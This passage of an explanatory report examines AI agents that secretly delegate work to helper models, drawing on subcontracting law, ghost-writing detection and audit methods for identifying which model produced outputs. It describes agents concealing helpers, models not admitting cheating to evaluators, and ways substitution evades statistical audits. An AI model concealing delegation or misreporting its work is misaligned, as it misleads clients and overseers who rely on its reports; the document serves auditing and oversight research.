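A guarantee also has to cover the client's whole loss. Suppose the vendor promises 90 fixes per 100 bugs and refunds $100 for each fix short of that. On the closed network the agent fixes 60, so the vendor owes $3,000. If each of the 30 missing fixes costs the client $2,000 in lost sales, the refund covers a twentieth of its $60,000 loss. The client would have been better off knowing in advance that the agent depended on a helper, because it could then have bought a different agent.

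The argument is weakest when a client uses today's results to decide what to trust an agent with tomorrow, because the client then needs to know who produced them. Federal buyers have long recognised this. The traditional text of their regulation advises them to consider the past performance of key staff and of subcontractors who will do major parts of the work, as well as the bidder's own. A bidder's good record then counts for less if the people who earned it will not be doing the new job.

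Delegation can expose a client's data even when the result is perfect. The payments agent sent source code to an outside model along with 40 bugs, and a refund would not undo that disclosure. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a client needs the client's written authorisation to bring in another processor, and remains fully liable to the client if that processor fails in its duties. If the authorisation is general, the company must tell the client about planned changes of processor so that the client can object. The rule does not cover source code that contains no personal data, so the payments company would need a contract term to get the same protection.

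A client may also object to a particular helper, however competent. In *Sally Beauty v. Nexxus* (1986), a hair-care company's Texas distributor had merged into a subsidiary of one of the company's competitors. A US appeals court held that the company did not have to accept the subsidiary as its distributor. A software company could have a similar complaint if its coding agent consulted a competitor's model without disclosing it.

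Clients sometimes hire two suppliers so that one can catch the other's mistakes. If two agents each get 10% of answers wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. But if both forward every question to the same helper, which is wrong 10% of the time, they can both give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, and the client would take their agreement as confirmation. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale, where many agents depend on a few underlying models and fail together.

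### What changes when the subcontractor is a model?

A factory that subcontracts an order has to find another factory and ship the cloth, but an agent can call a helper in seconds and may do so several times in one task. Nobody could write a request for each call with a named supplier and a negotiated price, so consent would have to cover a class of helpers in advance, such as a list of permitted models with a limit on what data each may receive. The government's approval of a contractor's whole purchasing system works roughly this way, as does the list of inspected factories.

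Rules based on cost also carry over badly. The 50% and 70% limits are based on the assumption that a subcontractor who does most of the work gets most of the money. Opus's short advice to Haiku, for example, could account for little of the bill even when it determines the answer. The ostensible-subcontractor rule suits this case better because it depends on who performs the vital part of the job. Applying it would still require working out which part was vital and which model did it.

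A helper model has no payroll or premises for an investigator to find, and a vendor can switch to another one by changing a line of code. But the computers that handle a call to the helper can record it automatically, and the helper's owner usually sends a bill. A contract could give the client a right to inspect those records, much as the clothing brands could have asked for the inspectors' notes. A later section discusses whether such records can prove who did the work.

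### Accept liability or stop

Longer chains make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Suppose a user's assistant hires agent B, which hires C. Tomašev and colleagues start from the ordinary legal rule that each party is responsible to the one that hired it. The assistant's owner claims against B for C's mistake, and B claims against C. They worry that a long chain leaves an "accountability vacuum", because the user can't reasonably be expected to audit every link.

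They propose *liability firebreaks*, points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user against its helpers' failures, or stop and ask the human client for renewed authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email. They also propose a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

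The first option needs someone who can pay, and an agent has no money of its own, so its vendor or an insurer would have to back the promise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their framework that agents post a financial stake before starting work, but a stake the size of a small fee won't cover a large loss. The risk also grows with each added helper. If ten helpers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is about 18%. A vendor that can't see how many helpers are below its immediate supplier has no sound way to price the promise.

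The second option can wear out the person who gives permission. An agent that made ten calls on each of 100 tasks would send 1,000 requests if it had to ask before every call. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thought, and that a person with no real control could be included merely to take the blame. They would let low-risk work proceed without interruption and ask for a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. But unless the client sets the rules beforehand, the system that wants to delegate decides what counts as low-risk.

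Competition could undermine both options, because a vendor that skips the checks can offer a faster and cheaper service. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for mandatory checks on some tasks, including financial transactions and handling health data. They have not tested their proposed framework, so it is unclear how much the checks would cost or how often agents would stop.

Firebreaks would also do little about undisclosed helpers. A vendor that conceals its helper can skip the request for authority, and if the helper's work is good, the client has no loss to claim for. Making B pay for C's mistakes gives B a reason to choose C carefully, but not to admit that C did the work. To encourage disclosure, the contract would need to penalize the concealment itself, even when every result was correct.

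## How do universities and journals detect ghost-written work?

Universities dealt with undisclosed help long before AI agents existed. An employer relies on a degree much as the payments company relied on its agent's trial record, and the degree is misleading if someone else wrote the coursework. In 2006 the computer scientists Robert Clarke and Thomas Lancaster named this *contract cheating*, which usually means paying someone else to do assessed work. They studied a website where people put computing jobs out to bid and found that more than 12% of the postings were students' assignments. These students posted an average of four to seven requests each, so many did this habitually. A few accounts posted more than 50 requests, some covering several institutions, and probably belonged to agencies that were subcontracting the work.

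### Why surveys undercount it

In 65 studies going back to 1978, an average of 3.5% of students admitted paying for an assignment. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%. Many of these surveys relied on volunteers, had low response rates or did not promise anonymity, so students who had cheated could easily skip them or lie.

Curtis, McNeill and colleagues (2021) surveyed 4,098 students at 12 Australian institutions for *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*. They donated to charity for each response and, to encourage honesty, told half of the students that a charity of their choice would get more money if their answers were more truthful.

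To score truthfulness without knowing the truth, they used a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* credits to the economist Drazen Prelec. Students answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In simplified form,

score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

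If students predict that 2% will admit to buying an assignment and 5% do, those who admit it receive a positive score. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own behaviour is common. A student who has cheated will usually expect others to underestimate cheating, and will therefore expect a higher score for admitting it.

With this incentive, 2.46 times as many students admitted to submitting ghost-written work. Curtis and colleagues then adjusted for those who still lied, using the students' guesses about how many others cheat and how many cheaters would admit it. For example, if 4% of students admit to cheating and students guess that half of all cheaters would admit it, the estimated rate is 8%. The final estimates were 7.9% for buying assignments and 11.4% for submitting ready-made ones from file-sharing sites. These estimates depend on students' guesses about each other,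 so the rise in admissions is firmer evidence than the exact percentages.

Official cases reveal only a small share of ghost-written work. In *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating* (2021), Curtis estimates that over 95% of students who submit such work escape detection. When journalists exposed MyMaster, an Australian essay-writing site, the cases involved less than 0.2% of students even at the worst-affected universities.

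### What can a marker spot?

Markers who do not suspect contract cheating seem to miss it. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) describes two small studies in which researchers added bought assignments to ordinary marking. In Lines's study, markers graded 26 bought history assignments and passed most of them. In the study by Medway, Roper and Gillooly, ten markers graded two bought assignments. Nobody in either study identified the bought work. Of the 26 history assignments, 23 also appeared acceptable to software that looks for copied text, which cannot detect a ghostwritten essay that copies nothing.

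Dawson and Sutherland-Smith told their markers what to look for. They bought 48 assignments from 13 websites and mixed them with real students' work. Each marker received six bought and 14 genuine assignments. After marking this first batch, the markers attended a three-hour workshop, where they discussed the four assignments that had caused the most mistakes, learned which ones were bought, and wrote a list of warning signs for their own course. They then judged a new batch.

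| Markers | Warned? | Bought work caught | Genuine work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, and Medway and colleagues | No | None | Not measured |
| Pilot study, 7 markers in psychology | Yes | 62% | 4% |
| Main study, 15 markers in four subjects, before the workshop | Yes | 58% | 17% |
| The same 15 markers after the workshop | Yes | 82% | 13% |

The rise from 58% to 82% was statistically significant, but the fall in false accusations was not. The study had no comparison group that skipped the workshop, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

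Before the workshop, 41% of the markers' accusations were wrong, and the proportion would probably be higher in a normal class. If a fraction *p* of assignments are bought, markers catch a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flag a fraction *f* of the rest, then

share of accusations that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the experiment *p* was 0.30. With the trained markers' rates of 82% and 13%, the formula gives 73%, which matches what the researchers found. If only 5% of assignments were bought, 25% of the same markers' accusations would be correct. In a class of 1,000, they would catch 41 of the 50 buyers and accuse about 124 innocent students. Having a second marker confirm each accusation would help less than it seems, because both markers are likely to misjudge some of the same genuine assignments.

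Markers do best when they know the course. Deakin University (2018), where Dawson and Sutherland-Smith work, advises its markers to look for theory from the wrong discipline and for missing tables or reflections. One essay site answered a question about psychological development with theories of development from medicine. By contrast, the television programme *Good Morning America* gave four former admissions officers five college application essays, one of which had been bought, and none identified it. In Deakin University's *Don’t believe Good Morning America*, Dawson replies that the Deakin studies used more markers and more assignments. The television test shows very little, since four people guessing at random would all miss the bought essay 41% of the time.

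### Comparing a submission with earlier work

A teacher who knows a student's writing may notice when an essay sounds like someone else. In *stylometry*, software counts features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words in the student's earlier work, then checks whether the new essay falls within the usual range. Doing this by hand is slow, so Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2019), in *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, tested an early version of a tool from Turnitin, which makes a widely used plagiarism checker.

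The comparison works only if the student wrote the earlier sample. A student who bought every essay from the same writer will look consistent, and if a student bought the first essay but wrote the second, suspicion will fall on the second. Honest students can also fail the comparison, because their writing changes as they learn and a laboratory report does not read like a personal reflection. A mismatch therefore justifies asking questions but does not prove that the student cheated.

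Stylometry also cannot detect help with ideas. If a friend explains how to solve a problem and the student writes up the solution, the style will match the student's other work. Likewise, when Opus advises Haiku, the answers will still be in Haiku's style.

### What changed when AI could write the essay

With generative AI, students no longer had to find a ghostwriter, pay and wait. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Like the unwarned markers described earlier, these markers did not know about the experiment, and they failed to flag 94% of the answers. The answers also earned higher grades on average than real students' work.

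In the Higher Education Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 94% of British undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work. Many of them used it to explain concepts or summarise reading, so the figure does not measure ghost-writing. According to Advance HE, a British charity that works with universities, fewer students reported directly generating text than in 2025.

The Office for Students, England's university regulator, worked with Advance HE to talk to more than 300 students and staff about AI between June and September 2026. The regulator's *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge the work is meant to test. It also finds that detection tools are not consistently reliable and that universities usually cannot establish whether a student followed their AI policy. Josh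 Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy, considers the software too unreliable for disciplinary cases, according to 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* story. The same article quotes students who had seen classmates finish an assessment in minutes with AI and get similar marks to those who did the work.

Human markers struggle to tell AI-written answers from weaker students' work. FE Week, a newspaper about further education in England, describes a study in which markers looked for AI-written scripts. Typical signs, such as superficial answers that drift from the question, were also common in weaker students' work, which led to false accusations. Markers who rely on these signs will therefore tend to accuse the students who most need help.

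### Asking the student, or watching the student work

Since universities cannot reliably identify AI-written essays, many have begun questioning or supervising students. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) describes deans experimenting with oral defences, in which students answer questions about their submitted work. A student who bought an essay and never read it closely will struggle to explain why it uses one method or what would change if an assumption were false.

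Comparable hit rates for oral questioning are scarce, so nobody can yet compare it with the marker studies. Its value depends on how often non-authors fail. If 95% of genuine authors and 50% of students who bought their essays pass, a pass raises the odds that the student wrote the essay by a factor of only 1.9. If buyers study their essays and 90% pass, the factor falls to about 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence of authorship. It still shows that the student understands the essay, which may be what the university cares about most.

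Students who wrote their own work can still fail an oral exam for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. Hurst warns that examiners who mark fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer (*In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, 2026). Wright and Ji similarly fear that universities will reward students who already speak well without teaching the others how (*AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, 2026).

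Universities can also supervise assessments, which makes ghost-writing difficult in the first place instead of detecting it later. The Office for Students says that secure assessments, such as closed-book exams, will often be the most effective. In *Making AI work for students* (2026), Fleming and Harrison-Graves praise the University of Bath, where every assessment must either take place without AI or assume that students will use it. This separates what students can do alone from what they can do with help, and an evaluator needs to make the same distinction for an agent.

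Some universities object that in-person exams are unrealistic. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost argues that going back to pen and paper is a poor test of students' skills. The objection has some force, because a three-hour exam cannot show how well a student would carry out a ten-week project. Exams also show unaided work only if invigilators can keep devices such as AI glasses out of the room. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports on a New Zealand case involving smart glasses, which an expert calls the tip of the iceberg.

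### Ghosts and guests in medical journals

Medical journals face the same problem among professionals, and have mostly relied on disclosure instead of examination. A *ghost author*, such as a writer hired by a drug company, contributes substantially to an article but is not named on it. An *honorary* or *guest* author is named despite contributing too little to deserve it. An agent that forwards an entire task and submits the answer would be an honorary author, and its helper would be the ghost author.

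Many journals follow the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), under which an author must meet all four conditions:

1. contribute substantially to the design of the work or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the article or revise it critically for important content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for the work, including helping to resolve questions about its accuracy or integrity.

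A helper model could plausibly do the work in the first two, but it cannot be held accountable, so under rules like these a journal has to record its help outside the author list.

Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011), in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, asked the corresponding authors of 896 articles from 2008 about everyone's contributions, and 630 replied. They compared the answers with a survey of articles from 1996:

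| Articles with | 1996 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Honorary authors | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Ghost authors | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Either or both | 29.2% | 21.0% |

The fall in ghost authorship was statistically significant, but the fall in honorary authorship was not. In 2008 ghost authors were most common in research articles, at 11.9%, compared with 5.3% in editorials. These figures rely on the people who submitted the articles to report their own misconduct, so the true rates could be higher. In *Honorary and ghost authorship*, a commentary on the study, Baskin and Gross (2011) judged that the practice had not substantially declined and called for tighter standards.

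Survey estimates of honorary authorship depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, combined 19 surveys. When surveys asked whether any co-author had contributed too little, without giving criteria, 26% of respondents said yes. When surveys mentioned the ICMJE criteria, 18% did. But when respondents listed what each co-author had done and the researchers applied the criteria themselves, the figure was 51%. Many respondents apparently thought that supervising the team or obtaining funding was enough to justify authorship. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rate the surveys' quality as low, and most had response rates under 50%, but the gap between 18% and 51% is still large enough to take seriously.

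### Did disclosure rules help?

The evidence that rules reduced hidden authorship is modest. Ghost authorship fell between 1996 and 2008 as journals paid more attention to the problem, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the rules caused the drop. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues found that honorary authorship, measured from lists of contributions, fell by 1.3% a year between 2011 and 2021, with a margin of error from almost no change to a fall of 2.5% a year.

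Knowing the rules does not always stop researchers from breaking them. *Undeserved authorship in surgical research* reports a survey of 86 surgeons, 87.2% of whom knew the ICMJE criteria. Even so, 47.7% had added a colleague as an author out of courtesy in the previous ten years, most often to help that person's career. The ICMJE also does not monitor how journals apply its recommendations, as Teixeira da Silva and Daly (2023) point out in *Editors and Authors of Medical Journals Should Be Mindful*.

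Signed statements help editors detect guest authors more than ghost authors. Fonnes, Andresen and colleagues (2024), in *A simple form could prevent authorship issues in Cochrane manuscripts*, studied an editorial group that required every listed author to sign a form before peer review marking which tasks they had done. The group received 276 of 277 forms or replies, covering 44 manuscripts, and found problems in 14. Six people were removed from the author lists as a result. But only listed authors receive the form, so editors cannot use it to find a ghost author whom everyone agrees to leave out. Fonnes and colleagues think it may have prevented one ghost authorship, in a manuscript where contributors asked to be added.

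### What carries over to AI agents?

Markers found ghost-writing only when they suspected it, and evaluators who assume that an agent did its own work may be just as likely to miss a helper. Evaluators who do check also need to consider false accusations. If few agents delegate secretly and a test wrongly flags 13% of honest ones, most of the vendors accused will be honest.

Comparing an agent's work with its earlier work again requires a sample that the agent certainly produced unaided. A vendor's past results aren't enough, because a helper may have contributed to those too. Unlike a student, an agent can repeat hundreds of similar tasks under supervision without getting tired, so evaluators can compare success rates instead of style. If the payments agent fixes 60 of 100 bugs under supervision and 90 of 100 similar bugs elsewhere, something other than its unaided ability probably explains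 the gap. However, the supervised sample goes out of date whenever the vendor changes the model. The next section considers whether a model's outputs are distinctive enough to identify it, and a later section explains how to set up a supervised test.

Oral examination carries over less well to AI agents. A student has to study a bought essay before defending it, but an agent receives the helper's solution in its context and can often explain it immediately. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. If a helper supplies the two prime factors of a very large number, the agent can show they are correct by multiplying them, even if it could never have found them. An examiner could not tell from this accurate explanation who found the factors.

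An examiner could ask the agent to solve a similar new problem, such as a variation on the bug it has just fixed. That tests the relevant ability, but an agent with a network connection can send the new problem to the same helper in seconds, as a student wearing smart glasses could. Asking the agent whether it had help is no more reliable, judging by the models that failed to admit cheating to the UK AI Security Institute.

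Contributor statements could still be useful if clients word them carefully. If a client asks whether another model did "a substantial part" of the work, a vendor might honestly answer no when a helper supplied only 500 tokens of advice, even if that advice decided the result. The authorship surveys suggest asking instead for a list of every model the agent called and what each one did, so the client can decide what was substantial.

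Such a statement has the same weakness as the journals' form, because the person who signs it can leave the helper out. A human ghostwriter can come forward, as the contributors to the Cochrane manuscript did, but a helper model usually receives no information about where its answer went or whose name is on it. The company that runs the helper may be able to work this out from its records, which is how Anthropic came to accuse Moonshot and DeepSeek.

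## Can an agent's outputs reveal which model produced them?

An auditor who can question an endpoint directly and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the named model can often detect a different model from a few hundred answers. This is harder when only some of the answers come from the other model, or when the two models are closely related. With agents, a test can correctly identify the model that wrote the final text and still miss the helper that solved the problem.

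### The auditor's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a client pays for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, through an endpoint that returns only text. As before, P_spec is the advertised model's distribution of answers and P_actual is the endpoint's. Cai and colleagues start by assuming that the provider is honest:

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all the prompts x that the auditor draws from

H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some of them

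The auditor rejects H₀ if an honest endpoint would be very unlikely to produce the answers received. A good test has a low *false-alarm rate* (how often it flags an honest endpoint) and high *power* (how often it detects a substitution).

A test that takes H₀ literally would wrongly flag many honest providers, because providers choose settings that change the text without changing the model. They set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and may also discourage repetition or add standing instructions, usually without documenting it. A fairer test uses a composite null hypothesis, which is that the answers fit the named model under *any* legitimate combination of settings. Allowing a wider range of settings reduces false alarms but also makes a real substitution harder to detect.

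If the auditor rejects H₀, identifying the model that actually ran still requires a list of candidates and a way to find the closest match. A *closed-set* method always picks a model from the list, even if the true one isn't on it, while an *open-set* method can also return "unknown".

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

The standard early test comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each, and measures how similar the answers are. Similarity here is simply the number of positions at which two answers have the same character or token. The test statistic is

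difference = (average similarity among trusted answers) + (average similarity among endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. If trusted answers match each other at 12 positions on average, endpoint answers match each other at 14, and answers from different groups match at only 10, the difference is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To test whether 6 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 6 or more, the auditor rejects H₀, the hypothesis that both groups come from the same distribution.

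In simulations with 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing or watermarking a model. It almost always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it detected only 75% of switches between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

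Compression or different settings, rather than another model, could have caused the differences at those 11 endpoints. One endpoint's answers differed from the real Llama-3 8B's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but samples from the endpoint suggest that it was producing unusually uniform text, which a provider can cause through settings alone.

The comparison also requires a reference version of the model. Anyone can run a private copy of an open model, but for Claude or GPT the only reference is the developer's own endpoint. An outsider can check a reseller against that endpoint, or check whether the endpoint has changed since last month, but has no independent copy to check the developer against.

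### Questions that identify a model

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, tried instead to name the model. They looked for questions whose answers differ between models but stay consistent for each model, whatever its settings and standing instructions. From about 50 candidates they chose eight that worked well together. Useful types included questions about the model's own training, requests it should refuse, and sentences that mix languages. Even wrong answers can help, because different models make up different dates for the end of their training data.

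A small neural network learned to match sets of eight answers to models, and it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used this method for fingerprinting in their audit of resellers, in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed.

Newer methods can work with much shorter answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asks a model for one word, such as a random number from 1 to 100, and uses the distribution of answers as the fingerprint. Models favor some answers over others, a pattern that a single reply would not reveal. Bruckner also found that services that resell many models routinely list the same weights under several names, so finding the same fingerprint under two names is not in itself a sign of fraud.

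### Why not just ask the model its name?

The name a model gives for itself is weak evidence of its identity. Pasquini and colleagues found that only a small subset of models could correctly give their name or origin, and those usually gave a family name without the version. Others confidently gave wrong answers. OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT, SOLAR-10.7B as GPT-3, and Qwen2-7B as a DeepMind model.

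When a model misidentifies itself, the usual cause is training on text that other models wrote. A model cannot inspect its own weights, so it gets its name from training data or its instructions. Cai and colleagues found that models identified themselves much less accurately when a line in their standing instructions named a different model. Even without such a line, models gave the right size or precision less than 5% of the time.

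If a Kimi endpoint calls itself Claude, it may be forwarding requests to Claude, or Kimi may have been trained on Claude's answers. If it calls itself Kimi, it may be following instructions to do so. The answer is still useful alongside other clues, because models make distinctive mistakes about themselves. "Who created you?" was the most reliable identity question Pasquini and colleagues tried.

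### What the 2025 audits could and could not detect

Cai and colleagues tested the main methods on harder cases, especially compressed copies of the advertised model, whose answers differ only slightly from the original's.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it missed or required |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on writing style | A different model (about 98% accuracy in earlier work) or a different size in the same series (about 80%) | Compressed copies, where accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing |
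| Asking for the model's name | Often the family and developer | Size and compression |
| Comparing samples with a trusted copy | Full replacement of some large models by compressed copies | Compressed copies of smaller models (power below 20%) and partial substitution |
| Benchmark scores | A much weaker model | Compressed copies, which scored within half a point of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
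| Checking for identical answers with randomness switched off | Nothing reliable | Answers from several providers never exactly matched a local copy's in 100 queries |
| Comparing the probabilities of individual tokens | Even small changes to the weights | The provider must disclose the probabilities, and they vary somewhat with hardware and software |

In the partial-substitution test, some answers came from a compressed copy of the model and the rest from the original. When 20% came from the copy, the sample comparison flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged an endpoint that used only the original.

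Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was both widely usable and reliable against a determined provider. They saw more promise in hardware attestation, which a later section covers. It is still unclear how well sample comparison detects compression, because the 2024 simulations gave much more favourable results than their audit. The two studies used different mixes of models and types of compression, so an auditor should measure a test's power on the model in question before trusting a pass.

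### When one answer in ten comes from another model

Suppose an endpoint sends each request to a substitute with a probability of 10%. The chance that 22 requests include at least one substituted answer is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

But the auditor still has to recognise a substituted answer. Suppose the auditor's method flags half of the substitute's answers and 2% of genuine ones. The chance of flagging at least one substituted answer is about 68% (1 − 0.95²²). An endpoint that never substitutes would also produce at least one flag in about 36% of audits (1 − 0.98²²), so a single flag is weak evidence of substitution.

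With 200 requests, the auditor can count flags instead of relying on one:

| Endpoint | Genuine answers flagged | Substituted answers flagged | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% from a distinctive substitute (half flagged) | 3.6 | 10 | 13.6 |
| 10% from a close relative (5% flagged) | 3.6 | 1 | 4.6 |

Chance alone typically moves the honest total by about two flags either way. A total of 13 or 14 would stand out, but 4.6 looks like an honest result. The auditor would need roughly 20,000 requests before an excess this small reached three times the chance variation, and even then a slight difference in settings could explain it.

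The calculation is also valid only if the auditor's requests are as likely to reach the substitute as anyone else's. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek relayed requests only from some users of particular coding tools. An auditor outside such a group could send any number of requests and receive only genuine answers.

### Counting answers that the named model would rarely write

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution that tolerates honest differences in settings. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, collects one answer to each, and runs the answers through a private copy of the named model. At every position the copy assigns a probability *p* to the token that the endpoint returned. The token's *surprisal* is −log *p*, which is large for tokens the model would rarely choose. Each answer then gets a score:

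*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

The expected surprisal and standard deviation describe the surprisal typical of the named model's own answers at the same positions. If an answer has a total surprisal of 130 where the model would average 100 with a standard deviation of 8, *z* is 3.75.

Unusual settings raise or lower all the answers' scores together, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that stand out. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

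The auditor sets the threshold for odd-looking answers by generating answers with the private copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of odd-looking answers that honest audits exceed no more than 5% of the time, then uses the highest number as the threshold. The threshold was 7 for short answers from Qwen3.8-27B. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so a good share of those must look odd for the total to exceed 7.

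Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial endpoints. To measure false alarms, they used 26 endpoints that serve Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and appeared to be honest. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a brief check of the settings, since they couldn't see inside the endpoints. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and 23 of the 26 stayed below 1% for both short and long answers.

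To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from the named model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test detected these shares of the mixtures:

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
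| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

These results are much better than those of the older tests. When the researchers adapted Model Equality Testing to accept the same range of honest settings, it had zero power to detect 10% substitution on short answers. Its inventors might have got better results than the researchers did, but Cai and colleagues had already found the method weak against mixtures.

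The test is weak at detecting substitution by the previous release of the same model. Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform was nearly undetectable in long answers, even when it supplied a quarter of 400 responses. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect, so detection depended on how the provider ran the substitute as well as on which model it was.

An alarm also doesn't prove substitution. One Qwen endpoint documents that it adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Because the auditor needs the named model's weights, outsiders can't use the test on closed models such as Claude and GPT.

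### Why distillation blurs the evidence

The better a distilled student model imitates its teacher, the harder it is for a statistical test to tell their outputs apart. But the student keeps traces of its teacher that can help an auditor work out where the student came from.

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) reports that measuring how similar a student model's outputs are to each candidate teacher's does not identify the teacher, but that recurring sentence patterns carry a fairly strong signal. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, found that such patterns appear during distillation and survive later rounds of training. Methods built to recognise a named model can do badly on models derived from it. In a test reported in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only five of 22 derived models.

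Student models also pick up their teacher's habits of tool use. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared how 18 models use tools in simulated customer service, looking only at steps an agent could skip and still succeed. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent has to call a cancellation tool, but looking up the booking first is optional. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's optional choices 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did (81.0%). The ordinary version of Kimi K2 matched them only 70.2% of the time.

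Yang and colleagues distilled a model in a controlled experiment and found that its tool use became more like its teacher's and less like that of an unrelated model. This supports distillation as one explanation for the resemblance between Kimi and Claude, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove it, because developers may have trained on similar data or arrived at similar habits independently.

Finding Claude's style in Kimi's answers can't show whether the endpoint forwarded the requests to Claude or Kimi had learned from Claude, so we still don't know what Kimi can do unaided. Running a private copy of Kimi's published weights can help to settle this, since any Claude-like habits that remain must be in the weights.

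### What changes when an agent does the writing

The tests so far assume that the text comes straight from the model being examined. An agent may rewrite a helper's answer, combine it with others, test the result and discard whatever fails. Each step weakens the link between the final text and the helper.

If the agent rewords the helper's solution, the wording comes from the agent's own model, and a likelihood test may find nothing unusual. If it merges code from several helpers, the result doesn't follow any one model's distribution. Even when it submits a helper's code unchanged, it submits only code that passed the tests, which may not be typical of what the helper writes. A short bug fix also shows little of a model's style, since many competent models would change the same line in the same way.

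The auditor also needs a different reference, which is the same agent working on similar tasks in the same scaffold without a helper. Methods designed for direct questioning lose accuracy inside a scaffold. LLMmap identified the right model only 45% to 57% of the time when Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapted it to three coding scaffolds and 24 recent models in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*

### Identifying a model by how it works

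An agent's sequence of actions is a kind of evidence that a chatbot doesn't leave. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyses 143,209 records of coding agents at work and finds that agents with nearly the same success rates can work in reproducibly different ways.

Wang and colleagues use these differences to identify the model. They give an agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions. In one job, the first test run either works normally or fails with a temporary error. In another, a supplied test either matches or contradicts the instructions. They record what the agent reads, edits, checks and retries, and turn the six runs into 272 measurements. They then compare these with measurements from earlier runs of each known model in the same scaffold.

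The models behaved differently even on a trivial repair. DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests. The method identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the scaffold. When some of the agents ran on models outside its list, it correctly identified 71% to 76% of the known models and misclassified 12% to 15% of the samples from unknown models as known ones.

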